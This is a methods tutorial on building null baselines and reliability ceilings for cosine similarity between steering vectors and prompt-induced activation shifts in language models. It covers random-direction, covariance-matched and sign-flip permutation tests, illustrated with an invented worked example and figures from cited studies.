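# Null baselines and reliability ceilings for cosine similarity between activation difference vectors

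## What is being compared, and why a cosine needs two reference points

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of whether two changes push a language model's internal state in the same direction. One change might come from a written instruction, the other from a vector that researchers compute from examples and add to the model while it runs. If the two agree, that is some evidence that the instruction and the added vector work through the same internal feature. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). This fixed range is misleading because, with real data, unrelated vectors can score well above 0 and two measurements of the same vector can score well below 1.

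### The vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it carries a vector of $d$ numbers from layer to layer, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the name for the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4096. An activation, written $h(x)$, is the value of the residual stream for an input $x$ at one layer and one token position.

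Layers add their outputs to the stream, so the difference between two activations is also a vector that could be added to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with every weight matrix that touches it, so no single coordinate has a special status. It therefore makes sense to look at the direction of the whole vector, and a cosine does not change under such a rotation.

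A difference vector is the mean activation under one condition minus the mean activation under another. Often the data come in pairs that differ only in the condition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the model a question about taking 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activation at the answer letter. With $n$ such pairs the estimate is

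$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right].$$

The hat is a reminder that a finite sample produced the vector. Sometimes there is nothing to pair. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, sets 256 harmful requests from one collection against 256 harmless instructions from another, and the formula becomes a plain difference of two means:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h(x_j^-).$$

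On paired data the two formulas give the same vector, since the mean of the differences is the difference of the means. Pairing usually makes this vector less noisy than one computed from two unrelated sets of texts of the same size, because subtraction cancels whatever the shared question contributes to both members of a pair. Resampling the two conditions separately ignores the pairing and will usually overstate the noise.

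A steering vector is a difference vector that someone adds back to the stream to change what the model does:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. This recipe, with the mean taken over many contrasting pairs, goes by the name Contrastive Activation Addition. The same kind of vector can also serve as a measuring device. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, project new activations onto a difference of means to see whether a model has registered which kind of medical error a prompt describes as the costlier one.

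Prompts fit the same scheme. Take $m$ questions, run each with an instruction $s$ and again with a neutral prompt $s_0$ (or with none), and average the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[h(s \oplus x_j) - h(s_0 \oplus x_j)\right].$$

The sign $\oplus$ means that the two texts go into the model together. The resulting vector is the prompt shift. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compute this shift for system prompts such as "You love cats." relative to a neutral system prompt, so that the difference excludes the effect of simply having a system prompt. They measure it at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

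The choice of position can affect the cosine. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as an intervention on activations, as above but token by token, and find that it acts strongly on some tokens of the response and barely on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. A prompt shift averaged over a whole response can therefore differ from one taken at a single position. If the steering vector comes from an answer letter and the prompt shift comes from the start of the reply, a low cosine may reflect the positions more than the concept. The choice of layer raises a similar problem. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors from different depths, on the grounds that the additive stream gives them a common space. The cosine can then be computed, but a low value may also be due to the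 difference in depth. The safe default is to take both vectors from the same layer and position.

### The cosine

For the two estimates the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\hat v, \hat p) = \frac{\hat v \cdot \hat p}{\lVert \hat v\rVert \, \lVert \hat p\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, which is useful because a steering vector and a prompt shift seldom have the same length. But this also means that the shift from a prompt that barely moves the model can have a cosine of 1 with a vector that transforms its behaviour. Cosine similarity does depend on the units of the coordinates. Liu and colleagues standardise each coordinate before they probe, a common step in classification, and a cosine computed in these rescaled coordinates differs from one computed in the raw stream.

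*VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several values at once, also uses the cosine to check whether the vectors for those values overlap, because reweighting vectors that lie on one axis cannot produce a new direction. Interpreting the cosine poses the same difficulty there.

A cosine of 0.55 means that two vectors are about 57 degrees apart and that about 30 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other. This describes the vectors computed from the researcher's sample, but the claim of interest is about the vectors that an unlimited supply of examples would have given. The two cosines can differ because of sampling error.

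### Why 0 and 1 are the wrong ends of the scale

Sampling error lowers the cosine. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they add nothing to the dot product on average, but they lengthen both vectors, so the denominator grows while the numerator does not. Even two estimates of the same vector therefore fall short of 1, by an amount that depends on the data. For the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a small Qwen model, Varshney puts the expected agreement between two independent runs at 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Agreement can be much lower with less data. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so much between draws that the variation obscured real differences between types of training prompt, whereas vectors from 200 to 500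 examples agreed to better than 0.99.

Varshney calls the agreement of an estimate with its own repetition a "noise floor". We call it a "reliability ceiling" from here on, because when the question is whether two vectors share a direction, it is the most agreement one could expect to see if they did.

The lower reference point, the cosine expected between unrelated vectors, depends on how "unrelated" is defined. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared one steering vector in the model Qwen3-14B with 320 vectors generated under each of three definitions. When the vectors were drawn uniformly from the whole space, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they were drawn only from the eight directions in which activations vary most, it was 0.34. When they were computed from the original pairs, with the sign of each pair flipped at random, it was 0.58, partly because those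 vectors reuse the data that produced the steering vector. A cosine of 0.55 is therefore about 39 standard deviations from zero under the first definition but less than one under the third.

### An invented example

The following case is made up, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a team wants to know whether the instruction "Say how sure you are" shifts a model's activations in the same direction as a steering vector for expressing uncertainty. The model's residual stream has $d = 4096$ dimensions. For the steering vector, the team writes 200 pairs of short dialogues that differ only in whether the assistant's earlier answer is hedged. For the prompt shift, it runs 50 questions with and without the instruction. The two sets share no questions, and all activations come from the same middle layer, at the last token before the model's reply.

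| Invented data | Steering vector | Prompt shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 200 pairs | 50 questions, each with and without the instruction |
| Noise ratio $t$ | 22.2 | 33.3 |

The observed cosine between the two vectors is 0.55.

The noise ratio needs explaining. Write $\mu$ for the true mean difference and $\Sigma_\Delta$ for the covariance matrix of a single pair's difference. Then

$$t = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\Delta}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

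the total variance of one pair's difference, summed over all coordinates, divided by the squared length of the true mean. At $t = 22.2$ the random part of a single pair is typically $\sqrt{22.2} \approx 4.7$ times as long as the signal. That sounds hopeless, and in a space of two or three dimensions it would be. In 4096 dimensions it is quite ordinary. If the noise spread evenly over all coordinates, its standard deviation along the true direction would be only about 7 per cent of the signal's length, so practically every pair would lean the right way. The other 4095 directions hold the rest of the noise, and each pair on its own would still have a cosine of only about 0.2 with the true vector. Real activations do not spread their variance evenly, but the lesson holds: a vector can separate two conditions almost perfectly and still be a poor estimate of a direction.

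Averaging over n pairs divides the noise variance by n. The prompt shift is therefore the weaker of the two estimates, because its differences are noisier and there are a quarter as many of them. A team that compared its 0.55 with a perfect 1 would be attributing to the instruction a gap that may come from having too few questions.

### What the comparison is meant to show

"Alignment" can refer to at least three different questions, each of which needs its own standard of comparison, but papers often report a cosine as if there were only one.

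To test whether two difference vectors agree at all, we compare their cosine with what chance would produce. The simplest baseline is a pair of random directions, whose cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This baseline is very easy to exceed when $d$ is large. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gives a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for residual streams of 4096 down to 2560 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.05 already counts as more than chance. Baselines that preserve the shape of the activation distribution, or that shuffle the condition labels in the actual data, require a higher cosine.

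**Is the agreement specific to this concept?** Two vectors can agree more than chance predicts without sharing the concept in question, such as uncertainty or a fondness for cats. Blank and colleagues trained copies of a model on number sequences written by a version with a trait in its system prompt, and measured how far training had moved each copy along that trait's vector. As a control, they trained a copy on sequences from a version with no such trait. The control cosines should have been near zero but were about 0.1. That is small, but it is five or six times the random-direction standard deviation for models of that width, so the control result could have counted as a finding in a test against random directions alone. The right baseline for this question is a set of real difference vectors, built the same way for concepts unrelated to the claim. In the invented example, the team would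 want the cosine between its steering vector and the shifts caused by other instructions, such as to answer formally or briefly.

**Are the two directions the same?** The reference point for this question is the reliability ceiling. A cosine clearly below the ceiling is evidence that the directions differ. If the data cannot distinguish the cosine from the ceiling, the directions may still differ, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real gap. Varshney recommends reporting this second result as "no detected movement" and reserving "preservation" for cases that pass an equivalence test, with the tolerated gap fixed in advance.

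Steering vectors can point in different directions and still steer about equally well. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from the same samples with seven types of prompt, and found this despite cosines between the resulting vectors that ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise cannot account for the gaps, because they used 250 examples per vector, a size at which repeated draws of one prompt type agreed almost perfectly. Such a difference in direction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether an instruction and a vector are related, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to replace the instruction with the vector or claim that both work through one mechanism.

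The analyst first chooses the question and fixes the layer, token position and scaling for both vectors. The next step is to estimate the baseline that matches the question. The ceiling is estimated too, from how well separate estimates of each vector agree. It is worth putting an interval around the observed cosine and comparing it with the baseline and ceiling only after these steps.

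## Baselines from random directions

The simplest null baseline needs no data beyond the steering vector. It is the spread of cosine similarities between that vector and many random directions. This spread depends heavily on the distribution used to sample the directions.

### Every direction equally likely

Let $v$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let $u$ be a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine is $u \cdot v$. Uniform draws look the same after any rotation, so we can rotate the space until $v$ lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then just the first coordinate, $u_1$. Its mean is 0, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must therefore be $1/d$:

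$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \operatorname{sd}(\cos) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

At $d = 4096$, the cosine under this isotropic baseline has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The probability of a cosine of $c$ or more is at most $e^{-dc^2/2}$, which is about one in 800 million for $c = 0.1$.

The same result holds in any space. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies it to directions in the space of a model's $P$ trained parameters, where the variance is $1/P$, and notes that a vector of random plus and minus signs gives the same variance as a uniform draw. A check in that paper also shows why one random vector is not enough for a baseline. A single random sign vector had a mean cosine of 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ across the test items, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶. The interval excludes zero although the vector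 carries no information, probably because any one draw overlaps slightly with whatever the test items have in common, and an interval over items does not account for variation between random draws.

Real difference vectors easily exceed the isotropic baseline because a small shared component is enough. If two vectors each have a fraction $f$ of their squared length along a common direction, pointing the same way, and their remaining components are orthogonal, their cosine is exactly $f$. At $d = 4096$, an $f$ of just over 3 per cent puts the cosine more than two standard deviations above the baseline mean. Two prompts that both lengthen the input, or both make the reply more formal, could produce that much overlap whatever concepts they were written to express.

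*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this two-standard-deviation rule to compare steering vectors computed from text with those computed from images. For its three models, $1/\sqrt d$ lies between 0.014 and 0.018. The paper also reports that in the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. Both averages would be near 0 in an isotropic space, so this space is far from isotropic. The averages reflect a mean that all activations share. Subtracting one condition from another removes that mean, so these averages are not baselines for difference vectors.

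### Effective dimension

Once the mean is subtracted, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the remaining variation in activations. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along them. In trained transformers, a few of these variances are usually far larger than the rest. This is partly because of outlier coordinates, which are single entries of the residual stream with much larger values than the others. Broad properties of the text, such as its language or format, also contribute by moving many coordinates together.

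The effective dimension (also called the participation ratio) puts this unevenness into one number:

$$D = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ of the $d$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, $D$ equals $k$. Neuroscientists use the same measure for recordings from many neurons, and *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* gives values of about 5 to 8 for the motor cortex of two monkeys.

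Now draw two independent vectors $z$ and $w$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$. Their dot product has mean 0 and variance $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and each has an expected squared length of $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. If the actual lengths stay close to the expected ones, then

$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos(z,w)) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}.$$

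This is the isotropic formula with $D$ in place of $d$. In the invented example, suppose the team finds an effective dimension of 20. The standard deviation is then $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, so the observed cosine of 0.55 lies 2.5 standard deviations from zero, compared with about 35 under the isotropic baseline. The cosine still looks unusual, but the team can no longer rule out chance.

More data does not narrow this baseline. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the covariance by $n$, which shortens the random vectors without changing their directions, and cosine similarity does not depend on length.

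The team is not comparing two random vectors, however. It has one particular steering vector and wants to know how random vectors line up with that. With $v$ fixed, $z \cdot v$ has variance $v^\top \Sigma v$, so

$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos(z,v)) \approx \sqrt{\frac{v^\top \Sigma v}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}.$$

The fraction under the root is the share of the total variance along $v$, which can differ greatly from $1/D$. An effective dimension of 20 could come from 20 equally strong directions, in which case any $v$ in their span has a baseline standard deviation of 0.22. It could also come from one direction with 22 per cent of the variance and 4095 others that split the rest evenly. For a steering vector along the strong direction, the cosine would then have a standard deviation of 0.47, and about one random draw in nine would reach 0.55 or more. For a steering vector orthogonal to that direction,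 the standard deviation would be 0.014, slightly less than the isotropic value. Reporting the figure for the actual vector is therefore better, with $D$ beside it as a description of the layer.

The last case also shows that standard deviations are an unreliable way to estimate probability when a few directions dominate, because the cosines are no longer normally distributed. Counting draws avoids this problem. If $b$ of $B$ random vectors have a cosine at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Draws take almost no compute, so there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000.

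### Does the width follow the effective dimension in practice?

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models of 70 to 120 billion parameters play 144 two-player games. At each layer, they measured the angle between a direction for the model's choice and a direction for the payoff incentive behind it. They computed the choice direction as a difference of means and the incentive direction as the covariance between the activations and the payoff gap.

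Instead of drawing random directions for their null, they shuffled which game each pair of labels (choice and incentive) belonged to, 200 times per layer, and recomputed both directions from the real activations. Under shuffled labels, though, each direction is a randomly weighted sum of centred activations, which is nearly the same as a draw with covariance $\Sigma$. The formula therefore predicts a wide null where the effective dimension is low. Their results match this prediction, with rank correlations between the width of the null and the effective dimension ranging from −0.78 to −0.98 across the four models.

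Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so each correlation rests on fewer independent observations than there are layers. The null followed the effective dimension in all four models, but it widened with depth in three and narrowed in GPT-OSS-120B, so depth alone does not explain the pattern. Ferraz and colleagues caution that the trend in GPT-OSS depends on where in the response they recorded the activations.

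Incentive and choice go together across games, and their shuffle keeps each game's two labels paired, so even the shuffled directions tend to agree. The median angle in this null was near 55 degrees, a cosine of about 0.57. At the last layer of GPT-OSS, in a second set of recordings made at one uniform position, the real angle was 39 degrees (a cosine of 0.78), which was unremarkable against the null (p = 0.28). A random-direction baseline centred on zero would not have accounted for the agreement between shuffled directions.

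### Four ways to draw the vectors

The recipes below are ordered by how much of the activations' structure they keep, from least to most. This is usually also the order from most lenient to strictest, except for small principal-component subspaces.

| Recipe | One draw | Standard deviation of its cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $d$ independent Gaussian numbers | $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Permuted coordinates | The entries of the prompt shift in random order | At most $1/\sqrt{d-1}$ |
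| Principal-component subspace | A random direction within the top $k$ components $U_k$ | $\lVert U_k^\top v\rVert/\sqrt k$ |
| Covariance-matched | A Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma$ | About $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$ |

Unlike an isotropic draw, a random permutation of the coordinates keeps the real vector's entries, outliers included. But it destroys the link between each value and its coordinate, and with it every correlation between coordinates. If one coordinate holds half the squared length of both the steering vector and the prompt shift, with the same sign, that coordinate alone contributes 0.5 to their cosine. A random permutation aligns the two large entries with probability 1/4096, so the agreement looks extraordinary against this baseline, even if every difference vector in the model has the same outlier. The standard deviation is no larger than in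 the isotropic case, however uneven the entries are. The mean can move away from zero if the entries of both vectors have non-zero averages. Anyone who uses this baseline should permute only one of the vectors, because applying the same permutation to both leaves the cosine unchanged.

The next recipe draws directions uniformly from the span of the top $k$ principal components. Luo and colleagues used it for their eight-direction draws at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The resulting cosines had a standard deviation of 0.338, and 90 per cent of them fell between −0.554 and 0.574, compared with −0.022 to 0.024 for the isotropic draws.

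These figures also imply that the steering vector lies almost entirely within eight directions out of thousands. From the formula in the table, its projection onto the eight components has $0.338 \times \sqrt 8 \approx 0.955$ of its full length, or about 91 per cent of its squared length. With 320 draws, the estimate of 0.955 could be off by about 0.06 either way, though the true value cannot exceed 1. As a check, a vector with that projection should have a cosine above 0.5 with about 7 per cent of the draws, and Luo and colleagues counted 7.8 per cent. Any other difference vector concentrated in the same eight directions could easily have a cosine of 0.3 with this one by chance.

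The weakness of this recipe is that the baseline depends on the choice of $k$. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.35 with 8 dimensions but only 0.14 with 50, so an analyst who chooses $k$ after seeing the cosine can also choose whether it exceeds the baseline. With $k = 8$, the recipe also gives the first eight components equal weight and ignores the rest, which is how a small subspace can produce a wider baseline than the full covariance does.

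Covariance-matched draws avoid the cutoff by weighting every direction by its actual variance. They do not require the full $d \times d$ covariance matrix. One can subtract the mean from $N$ activations, multiply each by an independent standard Gaussian random number, and add up the results. The sum has the covariance of the sample, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the cosine.

Random-direction baselines have a precedent in neuroscience. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another to test whether activity before a reach uses the same directions as activity during it. They took the top ten principal components of each phase and found that the movement components captured almost none of the preparatory variance, relative to the most that any ten directions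 could capture. For their baseline, they drew 10,000 sets of random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings over the whole task.

A covariance-matched baseline makes high cosines less surprising, which is the effect that concerns users of steering vectors, but it also makes low ones more surprising, as it did with the low overlap here. Ten directions drawn uniformly from a 127-dimensional space capture on average only 8 per cent of the variance, so a low overlap would have looked like chance against an isotropic baseline. The covariance-matched subspaces overlapped more than that, and the real overlap was significantly below theirs (p < 0.001). *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* later found the same low overlap relative to random subspaces, in both recordings and a network model.

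### Which covariance to use

Different choices of $\Sigma$ can give baselines of quite different widths. The obvious choice is the covariance of raw activations over a broad collection of texts. It describes how the model's states vary in general, so it suits testing whether two vectors agree more than arbitrary patterns of variation would. The texts should be of the same kind as those used for the difference vectors, and the activations should come from the same layer and token position. Much of the raw variance may come from topic or format, which a paired design cancels, so this baseline can be too wide for some vectors and too narrow for others.

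Subtracting the mean first is essential. UniAR's average cosine of 0.75 implies that, for activations scaled to length 1, an uncentred matrix would have at least three quarters of its trace in a single direction, giving an effective dimension below 2.

Raw activations that pool both conditions have a subtler problem. If half the texts are hedged and half are not, the gap between the two groups is itself a source of variance, so the pooled covariance contains the steering direction:

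$$\Sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \tfrac14\,\mu\mu^\top,$$

where $\mu$ is the true difference between the group means. The null then partly consists of the effect under test. In the invented example the extra term could make up about 2 per cent of the total variance. That sounds negligible, but all of it lies along the steering vector. If the standard deviation was 0.22 without the term, it would rise to as much as 0.26, and 0.55 would lie 2.1 standard deviations out instead of 2.5. Subtracting each condition's own mean before computing the covariance removes the term. The same concern applies to principal components. When a steering vector lies almost wholly within the top few, it is worth checking whether the contrast helped to define them.

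The covariance of the pair differences, $\Sigma_\Delta$, describes how individual differences scatter around their mean, so vectors drawn from it resemble difference vectors made of sampling noise alone. This baseline therefore tests only whether such noise could explain a similarity. To test whether a noisy prompt shift could have reached a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the steering vector by chance, the team would use the covariance of its 50 differences between prompted and unprompted activations, again with the mean removed. The within-condition covariance of raw activations is a sensible default, and it is the better choice when the concern is that two vectors agree because both follow the model's dominant directions.

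Small samples distort the effective dimension. With $N$ examples the estimate $\hat D$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\hat D} \approx \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{N},$$

so a true value of 20 looks like 14 with 50 examples and like 18 with 200. The baseline $1/\sqrt{\hat D}$ is then too wide. The formula for a fixed $v$ suffers much less, because it needs only the variance along one direction and the total, and both are easy to estimate without bias as long as $v$ comes from other data.

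A random direction drawn with a well-chosen covariance has the right spread, but it lacks whatever the texts and the fitting procedure contribute to a fitted direction. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the hint that influenced the answer. In one model, interventions along a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than interventions along a random direction with matched geometry, in all three random seeds. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. The study measured effects on the model's output rather than cosines, but the difference between the two controls matters for cosines too. A baseline includes the influence of the texts and the fitting procedure only if its null vectors are fitted to the same data in the same way.

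## Baselines from shuffled labels and flipped pairs

The analyst shuffles the condition labels across the activations and recomputes the difference vector, repeating this many times to produce the shuffled-label baseline. Shuffling removes only the systematic relation between label and activation. The texts, layer, token position and averaging stay the same, so the null vectors still reflect the influence of the texts and the fitting procedure.

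### The procedure for one vector

Suppose the steering vector $\hat v$ and the prompt shift $\hat p$ come from separate data. Hold $\hat p$ fixed and randomise $\hat v$.

With unpaired data, the null baseline comes from pooling the $n_+$ and $n_-$ activations, randomly reassigning the labels with the same group sizes, recomputing the difference of means, and recording its cosine with $\hat p$. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent social roles from the individual to the institutional level, does this 20,000 times with 75 roles in five groups of 15. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, which is right when one vector has an arbitrary sign, as a principal component does. A one-sided test is appropriate for a claim that a prompt and a steering vector agree, because their cosine should then be positive.

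The vector must be rebuilt from the shuffled labels at every draw. *The Granularity Axis* also includes a test that kept the original axis and shuffled only the labels of the roles' positions along it. That test gave stronger evidence that the groups fall in the expected order, but the axis had already been chosen partly using the real labels.

With paired data, exchanging the two labels of a pair turns its difference $d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$ into $-d_i$. Each draw therefore gives every pair a random sign $\epsilon_i$, plus or minus with equal probability:

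$$\hat v^{(b)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i.$$

This takes no further runs of the model. Let $a_i$ be the dot product of $d_i$ with $\hat p/\lVert\hat p\rVert$. Then

$$\cos{}^{(b)} = \frac{\sum_i \epsilon_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\epsilon_i\epsilon_j\, d_i\cdot d_j}}.$$

For 200 pairs, one computes the 200 values $a_i$ and a 200 × 200 table of dot products once, then does simple arithmetic on them for each draw.

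The shuffling has to act on the underlying data, not on cosines already computed for each pair. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that similarity scores between model outputs are correlated with one another, so they are not guaranteed to be interchangeable, and permuting them fails for that reason.

### The p-value and the number of draws

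If $b$ of $B$ draws reach the observed cosine, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$, as for random directions. The added 1 counts the real labelling, which under the null hypothesis is one of the equally likely arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that $b/B$ typically understates the p-value by about $1/B$, and criticises software that returns exact zeros. Zeros are especially harmful with several tests, because a correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of tests leaves them at zero. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added 1 is exact if the draws are all distinct and none repeats the real arrangement. With 200 pairs there are $2^{200}$ sign patterns, so repeats are not a practical concern.

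With few pairs, it is better to use every possible pattern of flips. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) compares two conditions on eight disjoint subsets of the same inputs, which gives 2^8 = 256 patterns. Its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/256, or about 0.008, however large the effect.

Too few draws can also make a test impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws from each of three null families and required p < 0.01 after correction for three comparisons. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. They later used 320 draws, which lowered the minimum to 0.0093. For cosines alone, 10,000 draws are again enough, because the standard error from random drawing is about 0.001 at a true p-value of 0.01.

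### Which vectors to randomise

Flipping the steering pairs while $\hat p$ stays fixed tests only the labels behind $\hat v$. The test could still reject if the prompt shift were pure noise that happened to lie near the steering vector. Running the test in both directions and reporting the larger p-value addresses this. In the invented example, the team would first flip the 200 dialogue pairs with the prompt shift fixed, then randomly swap the prompted and unprompted runs within each of the 50 questions with the steering vector fixed.

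Another option is to randomise both vectors. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, for search models that turn passages into vectors. They used 14 collections in which each human-written passage has a counterpart rewritten by a language model. Within each collection, they averaged the displacement from the human version to the rewritten one. The test statistic was the average cosine between these mean displacements over all pairs of collections.

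To build the null for any two collections, they randomly flipped the sign of each passage pair's displacement, independently in each collection, and recomputed the two mean displacements and their cosine. They did this 1,000 times, for all the collections at once, and the real agreement was significant. A separate test held the mean difference between relevant and irrelevant passages fixed and flipped only the displacements between human and rewritten text. It also rejected the null.

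Independent flips are appropriate only if the two vectors come from separate data. Three of the 14 collections draw on the same corpus, so their mean displacements could be similar even if rewriting moved passages in no consistent direction. Independent flips remove that similarity from the null. Only 3 of the 91 pairs of collections share a corpus, so the overlap can add at most about 0.03 to the average cosine.

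The problem is much larger when two vectors share a control, as when both subtract the mean of the same neutral runs. Even if neither condition had any effect, the noise in those runs would enter both vectors with the same sign. With equal, independent noise in all three sets of runs, the expected cosine would be about 0.5, but flipping pairs independently for each vector would give a null centred on 0. The randomisation therefore has to preserve whatever the vectors share.

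| Source of the two vectors | What to randomise at each draw |
|---|---|
| Separate data | The labels or signs of one vector, then of the other |
| The same questions, separate controls | One sign per question, applied to both differences |
| The same questions and the same neutral runs | The three condition labels within each question |
| The same texts, each with two labels | Which text each pair of labels belongs to |

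The last row describes the shuffle Ferraz and colleagues used for the incentive and choice directions. In three of their four models, these directions were closer than expected under this null only in the later layers.

### Exchangeability, and how grouped prompts break it

The p-value is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping them does not change the joint distribution of the data. For flipped pairs, the differences $(d_1, \ldots, d_n)$ must have the same joint distribution under every pattern of signs. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* proves that the false-positive rate then stays at or below its nominal level for any number of units. The units need not be fully independent, since the sizes of their differences may be related, but knowing which way one difference points must not help predict which way another does.

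Grouped prompts often violate this condition. Suppose the team's 200 pairs were really 10 scenarios with 20 paraphrases each. A quirk of one scenario would push all 20 of its differences the same way. The real steering vector averages these quirks over only 10 scenarios, but flipping each pair separately averages them over 200 signs. Relative to the noise of single paraphrases, the variance of the quirks in the null vectors is then a twentieth of what it should be. If the quirks tend to lie along the prompt shift, the baseline is too narrow and the p-value too small.

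The remedy is to draw one sign per scenario and apply it to all 20 paraphrases. With ten scenarios, this leaves $2^{10}$ sign patterns, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/1024. With five scenarios, the smallest would be 1/32, and adding paraphrases would not lower it.

Grouping does not always change the result. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests whether combinations of values in a persona have joint effects on a model's answers. It flips signs across personas that share 50 templates, and including the template in its statistical model barely changed the results.

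Luo and colleagues checked for a related problem in a follow-up experiment on factual claims. They kept only the flipped vectors whose signs were roughly balanced within each combination of prompt template and truth label, which left 225 of 320 for the Qwen model. The p-value for their main measure of steering moved from 0.181 to 0.155, and no verdict changed. However, in 19 of 30 tests, the activations varied systematically with template or truth label. The unchanged verdicts are reassuring, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish exchangeability.

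### Why flipped vectors resemble the original

An individual flipped vector can point close to the original steering vector or to its opposite, so its cosine with the original can be large in magnitude even though flipped vectors average to zero.

To see how close, let $u = \bar d/\lVert\bar d\rVert$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and put $u$ in place of the prompt shift in the formula for $\cos^{(b)}$. The numerator has mean 0 and variance $\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2$. The squared denominator averages $\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2$, because the cross terms cancel. If the denominator stays near its typical value,

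$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The sample size $n$ cancels, so more data does not narrow this baseline either.

Luo and colleagues derived this statistic and checked it on 128 pairs designed to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong). At layer 28, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Of the 320 flipped vectors, 25.3 per cent had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and almost 5 per cent had a cosine of at least 0.9. Cosines spread evenly between −1 and 1 would give nearly the same standard deviation and percentages.

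They then simulated 4,000 draws for each of 21 cells (three sets of pairs at seven layers each). The standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921 across the cells, and $A$ predicted it with a correlation of 0.979 and an average error of 0.075. Their earlier rule, based on a signal-to-noise ratio, had a correlation of only 0.26. All 21 cells come from two related series of Qwen models, so the size of the effect in other families is unknown.

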